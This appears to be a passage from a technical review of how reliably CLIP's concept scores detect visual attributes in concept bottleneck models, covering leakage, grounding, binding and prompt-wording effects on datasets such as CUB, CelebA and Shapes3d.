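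### Information that belongs to other concepts

A concept value may also contain information that its name doesn't suggest. Debole and colleagues measured this in two ways, starting with *leakage*, which is extra information about the class. They sorted the concepts by how strongly their human labels correlate with the class, weakest first. For the first ℓ concepts, they trained one linear classifier on the model's values and another on the human labels, and took the difference in F1:

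gap_ℓ = F1(model's values) − F1(human labels)

Adding up the positive gaps and dividing by the largest total possible gives a leakage score between 0 and 1:

LEAK = Σ_ℓ max(gap_ℓ, 0) / Σ_ℓ [1 − F1(human labels)]

In Shapes3d, the colour of the floor is unrelated to whether the object is a red pill, so a classifier given only the true floor colour can't find the pills. If a classifier can find them from the model's values for "red floor", "lime floor" and so on, information about the object must have leaked into those values. Leakage on this dataset was 0.81 for LaBo, 0.64 for the label-free model and 0.18 for the human-supervised one. This helps to explain how the label-free model could reach an F1 of 0.96 with such poor concepts.

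On CelebA, LaBo (0.42) leaked about as much as the human-supervised model (0.41), and the label-free model leaked somewhat more (0.53). The LLaVA-supervised model scored 0.99, perhaps because LLaVA was given each person's sex before it answered. No model scored above 0.10 on CUB, but this is weak evidence that the concepts don't leak, because the measure detects leakage only when a model's values predict the class better than the human labels do. Debole and colleagues warn that an inaccurate classifier will therefore appear to leak less.

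The second measure, *disentanglement*, concerns information about other concepts. The researchers trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict the human labels from all the model's concept values. If P_ij is the share of concept value i's usefulness that goes to predicting label j, and there are k labels, then the score for concept i is

D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij log_k P_ij

A value that helps predict only one label scores 1, and a value that is equally useful for all labels scores 0. LaBo averaged 0.18 on CUB and 0.28 on both CelebA and Shapes3d, and the label-free model was within 0.01 of LaBo on each dataset. The human-supervised model scored 0.75 on CUB, 0.74 on CelebA and 0.99 on Shapes3d. Attributes of real birds and faces occur together, so even a good detector may score below 1 on CUB and CelebA.

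For the CLIP-based models on Shapes3d, the value for "green object" also carried information about whether the floor or wall was green, and whether the object, floor or wall was lime, a neighbouring colour. CLIP evidently detected green without linking it to the object. On CelebA, "no beard" was among the most entangled concepts, and on CUB almost every concept value was entangled with many others.

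Across 75 trained models, concept AUC and disentanglement rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Debole and colleagues write in their abstract that concept accuracy and concept quality are not strongly correlated, but this describes the disentanglement results poorly.

### Kinds of concept and size of model

These experiments show only roughly which concepts CLIP detects well, because both groups mainly report averages over whole datasets. Its recall is higher for faces than for bird parts. In Shapes3d, its scores contain a lot of information about colours but little about the object's shape, although "cube" and "sphere" are common words.

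Debole and colleagues suspect that CLIP does poorly on Shapes3d because the computer-generated scenes differ from its training images. They think it unlikely that CLIP has trouble with colours and shapes themselves. The labels may also contribute. Eight of the 42 concepts are sizes, from "miniscule" through "slightly big" to "enormous", and a person shown a single scene would struggle to choose between neighbouring sizes. The colours include both green and lime, as well as blue, azure and navy blue. Confusing two of these similar colours lowers an annotator's score as much as confusing red with blue.

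Some of the CUB phrases are just as awkward. Few photo captions are likely to mention an "all-purpose beak" or an "eyebrow head". A low score for such a phrase could mean that CLIP's text encoder represents the wording poorly, even if the image embedding encodes the beak's shape. "Yellow throat" is ordinary English, so a low score for it would be stronger evidence that the image embedding lacks the feature. Results for individual phrases would help to separate these cases.

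Both groups took their concept scores from the same size of CLIP, ViT-B/16, so neither experiment can show whether a larger model would do better. Debole and colleagues think bigger multimodal models such as Llama 3.2 Vision might annotate more accurately, but they did not test any because of the computing power they would need. Comparing their annotators doesn't answer the question either, because LLaVA and Grounding DINO differ from CLIP in much more than size. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of a systematic study of different image encoders and vision-language models among the field's basic problems, and proposes a framework for one.

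## What the scores respond to instead

CLIP makes systematic mistakes on bird attributes. Sometimes the score depends on the species instead of what the photograph shows. If "a long tail" scores high for every photograph of a long-tailed bird, even one that shows only its head, the score lacks *grounding*, meaning that it doesn't depend on whether the named property is visible. Other mistakes are failures of *binding*, the attachment of an attribute to the right object or part, as when a red breast raises the score for "a red coloured wing".

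### Photographs of one class, with and without the concept

A test of grounding needs photographs of the same class, some of which show the concept and some of which don't. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues ran such a test in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*. They chose a class c₁, a concept k that is typical of it, and another class c₂ that never has the concept. One of their combinations was the Orchard Oriole, "long tail" and the Least Auklet. They then sorted photographs into three groups:

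- c₁ with the concept visible
- c₁ without the concept visible
- c₂

They averaged CLIP's score for the concept over each group and repeated the random sampling of photographs ten times. They used ten combinations from CUB, ten from ImageNet and nine from MonumAI. MonumAI contains 908 photographs of monuments in four architectural styles, with concepts such as "pointed arch". The scores below appear to be cosines multiplied by 100.

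| Dataset | c₁, concept visible | c₁, concept not visible | c₂ | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 0.50 |
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 0.40 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 0.40 |

On CUB, photographs that don't show the concept score 0.03 higher on average than those that do, while switching to another species lowers the average by 2.88. On MonumAI, the average drops by 0.07 when the concept is missing and by another 1.38 when the architectural style changes. The corresponding drops on ImageNet are 0.17 and 4.36.

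The failure rate is the share of cases in which the group without the concept has a higher average score than the group with it. Guessing would give 0.50. Because the comparison uses group averages, even a weak detector should do much better than that. Suppose a detector has an AUC of 0.55 and normally distributed scores, and each group has 30 photographs. The group with the concept would then have the higher average about three times in four, a failure rate of about 0.25. The observed rates of 0.40 to 0.50 are worse, but they come from only nine or ten combinations per dataset, so the difference between 0.40 and 0.50 means little.

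Kazmierczak and colleagues also computed the AUC for telling the two c₁ groups apart. It was 0.485 on CUB, 0.495 on ImageNet and 0.55 on MonumAI, all close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### Why the class has to stay the same

A concept score for an image x of class c can be written as

s_j(x) = b_j + g_j(c) + v_j(x)

where b_j is again the phrase's baseline, g_j(c) is the part that all photographs of the class share, and v_j(x) is whatever is particular to this photograph. When a test compares an oriole with an auklet, a score that only recognises species can pass it, because g_j differs between the two. When both photographs show orioles, g_j(c) cancels and only v_j(x) can separate them, so the same score would get an AUC of exactly 0.5.

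For CUB, if the spreads that the paper reports are standard deviations of individual scores and the scores are roughly normal, the AUC for telling c₁ photographs with the concept from c₂ photographs is about 0.85. It drops to 0.485 when the c₂ photographs are replaced with c₁ photographs that don't show the concept. Class-level labels could not have revealed this drop, which occurs with the same phrases and positive examples.

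One weakness of the CUB result is that Grounding DINO, not a person, decided whether each concept was visible. For example, one combination pairs the Whip-poor-will with "brown or grayish body". Almost any photograph of this bird shows its body, so when the detector found no such body, it probably missed it. Such mistakes pull the AUC towards 0.5, but they can't explain the ImageNet result, because that test used outlines of object parts from another dataset, PartImageNet++.

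Framing is a harder problem. Kazmierczak and colleagues point out that the photographs without the concept include many more close-ups, which tend to raise the score. A close-up of an oriole's head hides the tail but makes the species easier to recognise. If a visible tail adds 0.3 to the score and a close-up also adds 0.3, the two averages will be equal even though CLIP responds to tails. The test therefore doesn't prove that CLIP ignores the concept, but it shows that any response is too small to outweigh ordinary differences between photographs, which makes the score a poor detector.

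The test also can't separate the effect of the class from that of its usual surroundings. Another of the combinations pairs a Herring Gull with a Worm-eating Warbler. These birds differ in habitat as well as plumage, and either difference could produce the gap between c₁ and c₂.

Xue, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees*, found a similar imbalance by changing the text instead of the photograph. They combined a class name with a short description, as in "a bird with a red beak". On six datasets, which did not include CUB, replacing the description with one from another class lowered the similarity by 0.23 on average, while using a wrong class name lowered it by 5.91. On a dataset of flowers, the wrong descriptions scored 0.10 higher than the right ones. However, a language model wrote the descriptions for whole classes, so some "right" descriptions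 may have mentioned features that weren't visible in a given photograph, and some "wrong" ones may have been true of it.

### The right colour on the wrong part

Class recognition alone can't explain a high score for a red wing on a species whose wings are black. Selvaraj and colleagues give examples of this error from OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, listing the eight highest-scoring phrases for an orange, a red and a yellow bird from CUB. Seven of the orange bird's eight phrases contain the word "orange", applied to its bill, upper tail, throat, breast, forehead, wing and upper body. All eight of the red bird's phrases contain "red" or "rufous", applied to its breast, crown, belly, forehead, eye, wing and both sides of the tail. The yellow bird's list begins with a yellow throat, upper tail, bill and under tail.

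Next to these lists, the researchers print the highest scores from their own version of the model, which they had trained on some of CUB's human labels. It gives several of the same parts a different colour:

| Bird | Part | CLIP | Model trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | wing | orange (0.247) | black (0.627) |
| Orange | upper tail | orange (0.285) | black (0.532) |
| Red | wing | red (0.283) | black (0.624) |
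| Red | eye | red (0.290) | black (0.685) |

The two models use different scales, so only the colours are comparable. The trained model can also be wrong, and both models give the yellow bird a yellow upper tail. But CLIP's list for the orange bird includes both an orange throat (0.283) and a black one (0.256), which contradict each other.

The colour in these lists changes with the bird. Differences in baseline can't explain this, because they would give every bird the same list. CLIP's scores clearly respond to the bird's main colour, and the name of the part makes little difference.

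The lists for three animals from AwA2 look more like an effect of baselines. "Long leg" is among the top eight for a chimpanzee, a fox and a buffalo, and the chimpanzee's list begins with "hooves". All the CLIP values are 0.012 or 0.013, close to the 1/85 that each concept would get if all 85 shared a total of 1 equally. With differences this small, the order of the phrases is weak evidence about the animal.

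Selvaraj and colleagues give three birds as examples of the error but no count, so we can't tell how common it is. It is also unclear what makes a colour dominant. It may be the area the colour covers, though Yun and colleagues provide weak evidence against this. For colour concepts on CUB, they found no strong correlation between the size of a coloured region and how well a classifier built on CLIP's scores matched the colour to the species. The evidence is weak because their measure depends on the trained classifier as well as the scores.

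### Testing binding with two objects

Real birds are awkward for studying binding because the colours of their parts correlate with their species. In computer-generated scenes, researchers can give any object any colour, so *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (Lewis, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) used controlled scenes of two objects.

Scores on such tests depend on which wrong answers are offered. *Do Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Encode Object States?* (2024) describes a question about a picture of a red sphere and a blue cube. The right answer is "red sphere", and the wrong ones are "red cube", "blue sphere" and two random pairs. A model that registers only which colours and shapes occur can usually reject the random pairs, but it has to guess among the other three answers. It would be right about a third of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among all five, so a score above 20% does not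 prove that a model binds colours to shapes.

A stricter test gives CLIP two captions that use the same words in different orders. Yuksekgonul and a different group of colleagues used it in 2023 and concluded that CLIP often treats a caption as a *bag of words*, ignoring their order. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh repeated the test in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), then asked where the binding of attributes to objects gets lost. Either the embeddings don't contain it, or they do but the cosine between them doesn't reflect it.

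They used three sets of generated scenes. CLEVR has simple shapes, and the other two, PUG:SPAR and PUG:SPARE, have animals. The experiment had three parts:

1. CLIP chose between the correct caption, such as "red cube and blue sphere", and the same caption with the colours swapped.
2. For each kind of object, the researchers trained a linear classifier (a *probe*) to read that object's colour from the image embedding, and another to read it from the text embedding. They tested the probes on combinations of colour and object that the training examples did not include.
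3. They trained a single matrix A, multiplied every text embedding by it, and had CLIP choose between the captions again. The encoders themselves stayed the same.

| Scenes | Caption choice | Probe on image embedding | Probe on text embedding | Caption choice with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 0.56 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| PUG:SPAR | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| PUG:SPARE | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

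CLIP chooses the right caption barely more often than the 50% expected from guessing. Yet probes identify the colour of each object almost every time. Applying a single linear map, A, makes most of this information usable in the comparison.

Random guessing is too low a baseline for the probes' accuracy. Picking one of eight colours at random would be right 12% of the time, while a probe that knows the scene's two colours but not which object has which would be right half the time. Koishigarina and colleagues therefore also trained encoders to register colours without linking them to objects. Probes on these encoders reached 0.66 for images and 0.85 for text, clearly below CLIP's 0.96 and 1.00 on CLEVR.

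The result may not fully apply to birds. When the researchers added more objects to the CLEVR scenes, the accuracy of the image probes fell from about 0.9 to about 0.6, while the text probes stayed above 0.8. A bird has more than a dozen named parts right next to one another, so its image embedding may contain less information about which part has which colour. The matrix also helped less with real photographs. It raised the accuracy of a smaller CLIP model (ViT-B/32) from 0.63 to 0.69 on the attribute questions of ARO, a benchmark of real images with altered captions.

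Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, looked more closely at the embeddings. A simple sum shows how binding can disappear. Suppose that the embedding of a scene with a red cube and a blue sphere were

E_I(x) = u_red + u_cube + u_blue + u_sphere

with one vector for each colour and shape. A scene with a blue cube and a red sphere would have exactly the same embedding, so no phrase could score differently on the two scenes. CLIP's embeddings must contain more than this sum, or the probes would fail. Uselis and colleagues found that a sum with one vector per *object*, such as u_(red cube) + u_(blue sphere), accounts for 75% to 84% of the variation in CLIP's image embeddings.

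They did not find a simple rule for getting the vector of "red cube" from "red" and "cube". CLIP seems to treat each combination as a separate case, and its image and text encoders may treat the same combination differently. The researchers then trained their own pairs of encoders from scratch on generated scenes. With enough different combinations in the training data, these models learned a shared rule and could bind colours and shapes in combinations absent from that data. This is evidence, at least for simple scenes, against the suggestion by Kang and colleagues (2025) and others that recognising concepts and binding them are fundamentally at odds.

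### Why training doesn't correct these mistakes

If the caption of a training photograph is "red bird with black wings", most other captions in the batch will be about something else, so the words "red", "bird", "black" and "wings" will identify it in any order. Which color goes with which noun matters only if the batch also contains a caption such as "black bird with red wings", which will rarely happen by chance.

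Suppose a model ignores binding and gives the correct and swapped captions the same cosine with an image. If the swapped caption is in the batch, the correct one can have a probability of at most 1/2, so the loss for that image is at least −log(1/2), or about 0.69. Without the swapped caption in the batch, the loss can come as close to zero as it would with perfect binding.

Koishigarina and colleagues give essentially this explanation, and their experiment supports it. To train the matrix A, they added swapped captions to each batch, which made binding necessary. When they trained all of CLIP's weights in the same way, its accuracy on the caption choice rose to 1.00 on all three sets of scenes, so CLIP can evidently learn to bind when its training examples require it.

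In *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions about how images and captions arise, some text encoders achieve the best possible value of the training objective yet can't distinguish a caption from a version with swapped, replaced or added words. Reaching this optimum therefore doesn't guarantee binding, though the proof doesn't show that CLIP's actual text encoder is one of these.

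The same reasoning may explain the lack of grounding. The caption "Orchard Oriole in Texas" fits a photograph of the bird's head as well as a photograph of the whole bird, so training rewards CLIP for placing both near the bird's name. If "long tail" is embedded close to the names of long-tailed birds, it will score high for photographs of those birds even when only the head is visible. This hypothesis would account for Kazmierczak and colleagues' finding of a large gap between classes and almost none within them.

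### When context is good enough

Recognising the class is often a sensible way to predict a concept. Someone who sees the front half of a Model T will assume that it has rear wheels, and will almost always be right. Some concepts require this kind of inference because nobody can see them in a still photograph, such as the AwA2 attributes "smelly" and "fast". After Selvaraj and colleagues trained their model on some of the human labels, both attributes were among its top eight for the chimpanzee.

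Context can also help the classifier. Kazmierczak and colleagues tried to remove its influence by keeping only the part of each score that comes from the concept's own location. Class accuracy then fell slightly, from 73.55% to 72.80% on ImageNet and from 65.05% to 64.90% on CUB. Their method removes context only partly, so the classifier may rely on it more than these losses indicate.

A score that responds only to context can still perform well across a collection. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 photographs show a species with a yellow belly, the belly is visible in 90 of those 100, and no other photograph shows a yellow belly. A score that is high for this species and low for all others would flag every photograph with a visible yellow belly, and 90% of the photographs it flagged would show one. Its AUC over the whole collection would be 0.995, making it an excellent detector for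 someone searching the collection for yellow-bellied birds. Within the species, however, its AUC would be 0.5, and it would wrongly flag all ten photographs in which the belly is hidden.

Such a score is reliable only if the link between class and concept stays the same. Suppose a new camera photographs the birds from above, so that only 20 of the 100 show their bellies. All 100 would still score as positives, but only 20% of those positives would be correct. The AUC would still be 0.96, because most of the comparisons would be with other species, which would still score as negatives.

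Context is also a poor substitute for the concept itself when the question is about one particular photograph. A mechanic can't use a score that is high for every car to check whether one has lost a wheel. Like the species vote on CUB's labels, a score that follows the species would mark a female Red-winged Blackbird as having the male's black breast. If a classifier then lists "black breast" as a reason for naming the species, the explanation is backwards, because the score was high only because CLIP had already recognised the bird.

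## How the wording of the prompt changes the score

To check a photograph for a bird's crest, a developer can give CLIP the prompt "crested head pattern", which follows CUB's attribute list, or "a bird with a crest on its head", or "a Northern Cardinal, which has a crest". The text encoder turns each phrase into a different vector, so the same photograph gets three different scores. A low score may result from the wording, and a high one may come from words unrelated to the crest.

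### The choices behind a concept prompt

Yun and colleagues put CUB's attributes into a template, as in "a photo of bird whose bill shape is needle", whereas Debole and colleagues used bare phrases such as "white wing". Prompts also differ in whether they use a bird expert's vocabulary or everyday words, and in whether they include the class name. A developer can also average the scores from several versions of a prompt.

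Rewording can change which concept scores highest. In the invented scores below, neither bird has a yellow throat.

| Prompt | Bird with a crest | Bird without a crest |
|---|---|---|
| "a yellow throat" | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| "crested head pattern" | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| "a bird with a crest on its head" | 0.26 | 0.23 |

On the photograph of the crested bird, the yellow throat scores higher than the crest with the expert wording, but lower with the everyday wording. The everyday wording raises the crest phrase's baseline from 0.21 to 0.245 and also creates a difference of 0.03 between its scores for the two photographs. A linear classifier can correct for a different baseline, but the phrase can't detect the crest unless its scores differ between the photographs.

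Real scores lie close enough together for this to happen. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) uses CLIP ViT-B/32 to compare real captions with altered versions for 22,000 image pairs. The median score is 0.303 for the real captions and 0.294 for the altered ones. Because the captions are long, the alteration comes after CLIP's input limit in 43% of the pairs. But even when the alteration is within the limit, the score drops by less than 0.008 in more than half of those pairs.

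Text embeddings can also be very similar when their meanings differ. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) reports that flipping a colour in a caption left the text encoder's last hidden state with an average cosine of 0.943 to the original. For flipping a relation between objects, the figure was 0.992. If two text embeddings t and t′ have length one and a cosine of ρ, the score of an image x can differ between them by at most

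|s(x, t) − s(x, t′)| ≤ √(2(1 − ρ))

At ρ = 0.992 the limit is 0.13, about fourteen times the gap between the medians of 0.303 and 0.294. The limit is only a rough guide, because typical changes will be much smaller and the reported cosines come from a step just before the final embedding. Still, two harmless wordings with nearly the same embedding can differ in score by more than a true caption and a false one. Both 2026 measurements use one of the original CLIP models, so they don't show whether newer image-text models are less sensitive.

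### What happens when the prompt names the class

In 2022, Menon and Vondrick proposed adding descriptions written by GPT-3 to the class names in CLIP's prompts, as in "California Gull, which has a long, black tail". Their method averages each class's prompt scores and picks the class with the highest average. Adding the descriptions raised accuracy, and the highest-scoring ones often suited the picture, so CLIP seemed to recognise the described features.

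Zang and colleagues tested this explanation in 2024 with CLIP ViT-L/14 on nine datasets. They compared prompts containing only the class name, the name with GPT-3's descriptions, the name with randomly shuffled descriptions, and the descriptions alone. The table gives accuracy in percent, with chance accuracy in the last column.

| Dataset | Name only | Name and descriptions | Name and shuffled descriptions | Descriptions only | Guessing |
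|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 71.6 | 75.0 | 70.1 | 22.1 | 0.1 |
| Food | 91.8 | 92.4 | 91.6 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.9 | 77.7 | 75.4 | 30.9 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.2 | 96.6 | 95.0 | 70.7 | 10.0 |
| CUB | 63.1 | 63.5 | 62.1 | 5.3 | 0.5 |
| Flowers | 77.4 | 78.9 | 78.7 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Stanford Cars | 77.3 | 77.6 | 76.5 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Aircraft | 36.1 | 37.4 | 36.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Oxford Pets | 93.5 | 92.2 | 92.4 | 6.4 | 2.7 |

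Shuffling the descriptions lowers accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on average, while removing the names lowers it by 60 points. On Oxford Pets, accuracy is slightly higher with the shuffled descriptions than with the correct ones. Shuffling lowers accuracy more on ImageNet, by 4.9 points, so the descriptions do contribute something there.

A simple approximation explains why the name dominates. Suppose that a prompt with class name c and description d has the score

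s(x) ≈ n_c(x) + v_d(x)

where n_c(x) comes from the name and v_d(x) from the description. If the right name adds 0.06 more than the wrong ones, and descriptions differ by only 0.01, the right name wins whatever description follows it. Xue and colleagues' experiment fits this pattern, since a wrong class name lowered the similarity about 25 times as much as a wrong description.

*What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) gives a more exact account of small changes to a prompt. It analyses prompts that training adjusts automatically, but the same geometry applies to a single score. Let f and z be the embeddings of the image and the prompt, both with length one, and let a change add a small amount ε of another direction v to z. The cosine then changes by approximately

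ε f · (v − (z · v) z)

The part in brackets is v with its component along the prompt removed. A change to the prompt therefore matters most when it adds something that matches the image and isn't already in the prompt, such as adding the correct species name to "has a long tail".

### Random words and averaged prompts

In *Waffling around for Performance* (2023), Roth, Kim and colleagues replaced the GPT-3 descriptions with random words or characters, as in "A photo of a waffle, which has jmhj, !J#m". They averaged the scores of 30 such prompts for each class. With CLIP ViT-B/32, average accuracy on eight datasets was 57.34% with the class name alone, 58.56% with GPT-3's descriptions and 58.57% with random text. On CUB, the figures were 51.28%, 52.47% and 52.38%. The larger ViT-L/14 model also did about as well with random text (68.95%) as with descriptions (69.14%).

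The descriptions do have some effect on CLIP's scores. When Roth and colleagues gave each class the complete list of descriptions for another class, average accuracy fell to 55.03%, which is worse than using no descriptions. On satellite images, it fell from 43.29% to 33.63%. But on CUB, where the prompts also name the bird species, accuracy stayed at 52.52% even with descriptions of the wrong bird.

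Nonsense can help because averaging smooths out the peculiarities of individual prompts. Suppose that each wording adds an error with standard deviation σ to the score, and that the errors of any two wordings have a correlation of r. The average over T wordings then has an error with variance

σ² [r + (1 − r)/T]

With r = 0.5, averaging seven wordings reduces the standard deviation by 24%, and no number of wordings can reduce it by more than 29%. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the wordings share. If CLIP has no useful representation of "crested head pattern", putting the phrase into seven templates won't help.

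Ordinary templates raise accuracy only slightly. When Roth and colleagues averaged 30 handwritten templates, such as "a tattoo of a …", accuracy over eleven datasets rose from 55.01% to 55.58%. On the bird dataset CUB, it rose by 0.18 points. These tests used class names. Yun and colleagues compared seven templates for concept prompts, but they used MIT-States rather than a bird dataset.

Adding a word to the prompt may also raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to the word's meaning. Naming the general category, as in "a photo of a bird: a …", raised accuracy on the bird dataset CUB from 51.28% to 52.23%, but the irrelevant categories "food" and "land use" raised it slightly more, to 52.47% and 52.62%. The one-point improvement from "bird" is therefore no evidence that CLIP used the word's meaning. Meaning probably does matter on satellite images, where "land use" raised accuracy by 8 points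 and was the best of the five categories tried.

### Descriptions without a class name

When the prompt omits the class name, the style of the description greatly affects accuracy. *Real Classification by Description* (Baron, Tankel and colleagues, 2024) compares short phrases, each about one part and one attribute, with freer sentences that may cover several features. A language model wrote both kinds, and the paper replaces class names with a general word such as "bird". The table shows accuracy in percent for CLIP ViT-L/14.

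| Dataset | Name only | Sentences without names | Short phrases without names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 65.6 | 26.5 | 5.5 |
| Oxford Pets | 87.9 | 49.0 | 17.1 |
| Cars | 72.1 | 12.1 | 7.6 |
| CUB | 62.6 | 19.8 | 3.6 |
| Flowers | 72.3 | 24.4 | 5.6 |
| Food | 78.7 | 65.0 | 40.4 |

On CUB, the sentences are more than five times as accurate as the short phrases. This gap reflects information as well as wording, because a sentence can combine several features. The sentences may also resemble CLIP's training captions more closely. Concept bottleneck models typically use short phrases about one feature, the less accurate style in this comparison.

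Such numbers depend heavily on details of the procedure. For Food, short descriptions without names scored 40.4% in this experiment and 3.6% in Zang and colleagues' experiment, although both used GPT-written phrases and the same size of CLIP. The cause of this gap is unclear.

Low accuracy without names also doesn't prove that CLIP's concept scores are useless. Differences between the phrases' baseline scores can cause errors. Many species also share the same features, so even a perfect detector for "long tail" couldn't tell two long-tailed species apart.

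Baron and colleagues avoided the second problem by testing one part at a time. GPT-4 wrote a true description for each CUB species, such as "a bird with red wings", and five false alternatives with other colours. CLIP, apparently the same ViT-L/14 model, chose the true description 33% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. It was right 38% of the time for colours and 23% for shapes. A version of GPT-4 that accepts images was right 72% of the time for colours and 81% for shapes.

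CLIP was right about head shape only 2% of the time. If it couldn't detect head shape and had no bias toward any of the phrases, it would have been right about one time in six. Some of the false phrases probably have higher baseline scores and beat the true one for almost every bird. The same effect could raise its accuracy on other questions, such as neck size, where it was right 59% of the time, so neither number is a clean measure of what CLIP detects.

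### False positives and false negatives

Zang and colleagues argue that badly chosen prompts have led researchers both to overestimate and to underestimate what CLIP can detect. A class name in the prompt produces false positives. "California Gull, which has gray back and wings" can score high because CLIP detects the gull, and the researcher then concludes that CLIP detects grey wings. Unsuitable phrases produce false negatives. A photograph can't show that a gull is "a nocturnal bird", and CLIP may detect crests but fail to match them to the phrase "crested head pattern".

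Zang and colleagues apply the second criticism to Yun and colleagues, who concluded that CLIP does not learn interpretable concepts for birds. The objection is reasonable, since CUB's attribute names come from a tool for identifying birds. But Zang and colleagues used a different list of concepts instead of rewording the same attributes, so their better results can't show how much of the earlier failure came from the wording. A direct test would compare the AUC of "crested head pattern" and "a bird with a crest" on the same photographs with image-level labels.

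To build their list, they took three million captioned web images, extracted the objects from the captions and asked GPT-3 for visual features that help to recognise each object. They then checked each phrase c against the images. X is CLIP's score for the phrase, and Y is 1 if GPT-3 considers the phrase relevant to the object in the caption and 0 otherwise. They ranked the phrases by the *mutual information* between the two:

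I(c) = Σ_y Σ_x P(x, y) log [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))]

This measure is zero when the score is unrelated to GPT-3's answer and grows as the two become more closely related. "White belly" gets a high value and "fish-eating" a low one. For a particular dataset, the researchers recalculated the ranking with the dataset's class labels and gave extra credit to phrases that apply to many classes.

The filter improves the list. Human judges considered 85.5% of a sample of the phrases visual, compared with 66.8% for LaBo's phrases. They also judged that 92.3% were not tied to a particular class, compared with 65.5% for LaBo's.

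However, mutual information doesn't require the property to be visible, because GPT-3 labels whether an object usually has a long tail without seeing the photograph. A score that varies with whether the species is long-tailed, but not with the tail itself, would therefore have high mutual information. Mutual information is also high when the relationship is inverse, so a phrase could in principle pass because its CLIP scores are lower for objects that GPT-3 labels as usually having the feature.

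### The human evaluation

Zang and colleagues conclude that CLIP learns visual concepts and that suitable prompts can bring them out. Their most direct evidence comes from Mechanical Turk workers, who judged 100 photographs from each dataset. For photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, three workers decided by majority vote whether the phrases that contributed most to the prediction described the picture. They judged five phrases per photograph on CUB and ImageNet.

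On CUB, 67.3% of these phrases described the bird, compared with 24.2% of phrases picked at random from GPT-3's suggestions. The workers also marked which of a class's typical features they could see in each photograph. The top phrases covered 71.0% of those features, compared with 27.0% for the random phrases.

The result is evidence in CLIP's favour, but it doesn't measure detection, because the workers judged only the phrases that mattered most to correct predictions. Nobody counted how often "white belly" scored high for birds without a white belly. Phrases that apply to many classes are also more likely to be true of any given bird. The judgements were noisy too, and two workers agreed on only 69.4% of them on average.

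The 67.3% also appears to include fine-tuning, because the intervention accuracy reported beside it matches that of the fine-tuned model.

### What frozen CLIP can do

The fine-tuning needs no human labels. CLIP first assigns a class to each training image using ordinary prompts with class names. For every class and phrase, GPT-3 then answers whether the class usually has the attribute the phrase describes. These yes-or-no answers become fixed weights. Training adjusts the last layer of both encoders until the concept scores, combined with these weights, reproduce the classes CLIP assigned.

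Zang and colleagues also tested the chosen phrases with the original, frozen CLIP to separate the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of choosing better phrases. They trained a linear classifier on the scores, then replaced the scores with GPT-3's answers for the true class. The table shows how often the classifier still named the right class, in percent.

| Dataset | Frozen CLIP | After fine-tuning |
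|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 21.9 | 32.3 |
| Food | 55.7 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.8 | 78.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60.0 | 80.0 |
| CUB | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| Flowers | 27.6 | 48.5 |

For CUB, the comparable figure with randomly chosen GPT-3 phrases was 3.6%. Choosing better phrases therefore accounts for a large part of the improvement, and that part supports the claim about false negatives. But even with the chosen phrases, the frozen model is right only about a quarter of the time on birds.

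Human judgements show a similar difference. On ImageNet, people judged that 44.0% of the top phrases described the picture with frozen CLIP, and 65.7% did after fine-tuning. So more than half of the phrases that had the most influence on frozen CLIP were wrong, even though the researchers had selected them partly because CLIP seemed to recognise them.

It is also unclear whether the fine-tuning improves grounding. GPT-3's answers are class-level labels, so the fine-tuning may only make the scores better predictors of what each species usually looks like. The intervention test can't detect this because it also uses class-level labels.

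There is some evidence that fine-tuning does more than memorise particular classes. The share of top phrases that described the picture rose by 7.9 points on bird species left out of the fine-tuning, and by 10.3 points on CUB after fine-tuning on ImageNet.

In *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?* (2024), Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues object that fine-tuning replaces CLIP's original embedding space, so the new scores may not be as generally valid as the original ones. They kept CLIP ViT-B/32 frozen and selected descriptions using labelled photographs. For each test image, CLIP uses the class names to pick three candidate classes. The method then looks for descriptions that score higher on labelled photographs of one candidate than on those of the other two.

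When only the selected descriptions were used to choose among the three candidate species, accuracy on CUB was 41.53%, compared with 3.47% for descriptions that a language model had assigned to each species. This gap exaggerates the benefit of selection, because guessing among three candidates would be right 33% of the time if the correct species were always among them. Randomly assigned descriptions reached 0.43%, close to the 0.5% expected from guessing among all 200 species, so at least that comparison evidently did not use the three candidates.

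The selected descriptions can be false. One example from Ma and colleagues gives an Eastern Towhee "greenish upperparts", though the male's upperparts are black and the female's are brown. The phrase was selected because its scores separate towhees from the other two candidates. A phrase's scores from frozen CLIP can therefore help tell species apart even if CLIP doesn't detect what the phrase describes.

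### When the user has already chosen the concept

A developer who wants a readable bird classifier and has no particular features in mind can reasonably select the phrases that CLIP handles well. If "white belly" works and "crested head pattern" doesn't, the developer can use the first phrase. Zang and colleagues' results are encouraging for this purpose.

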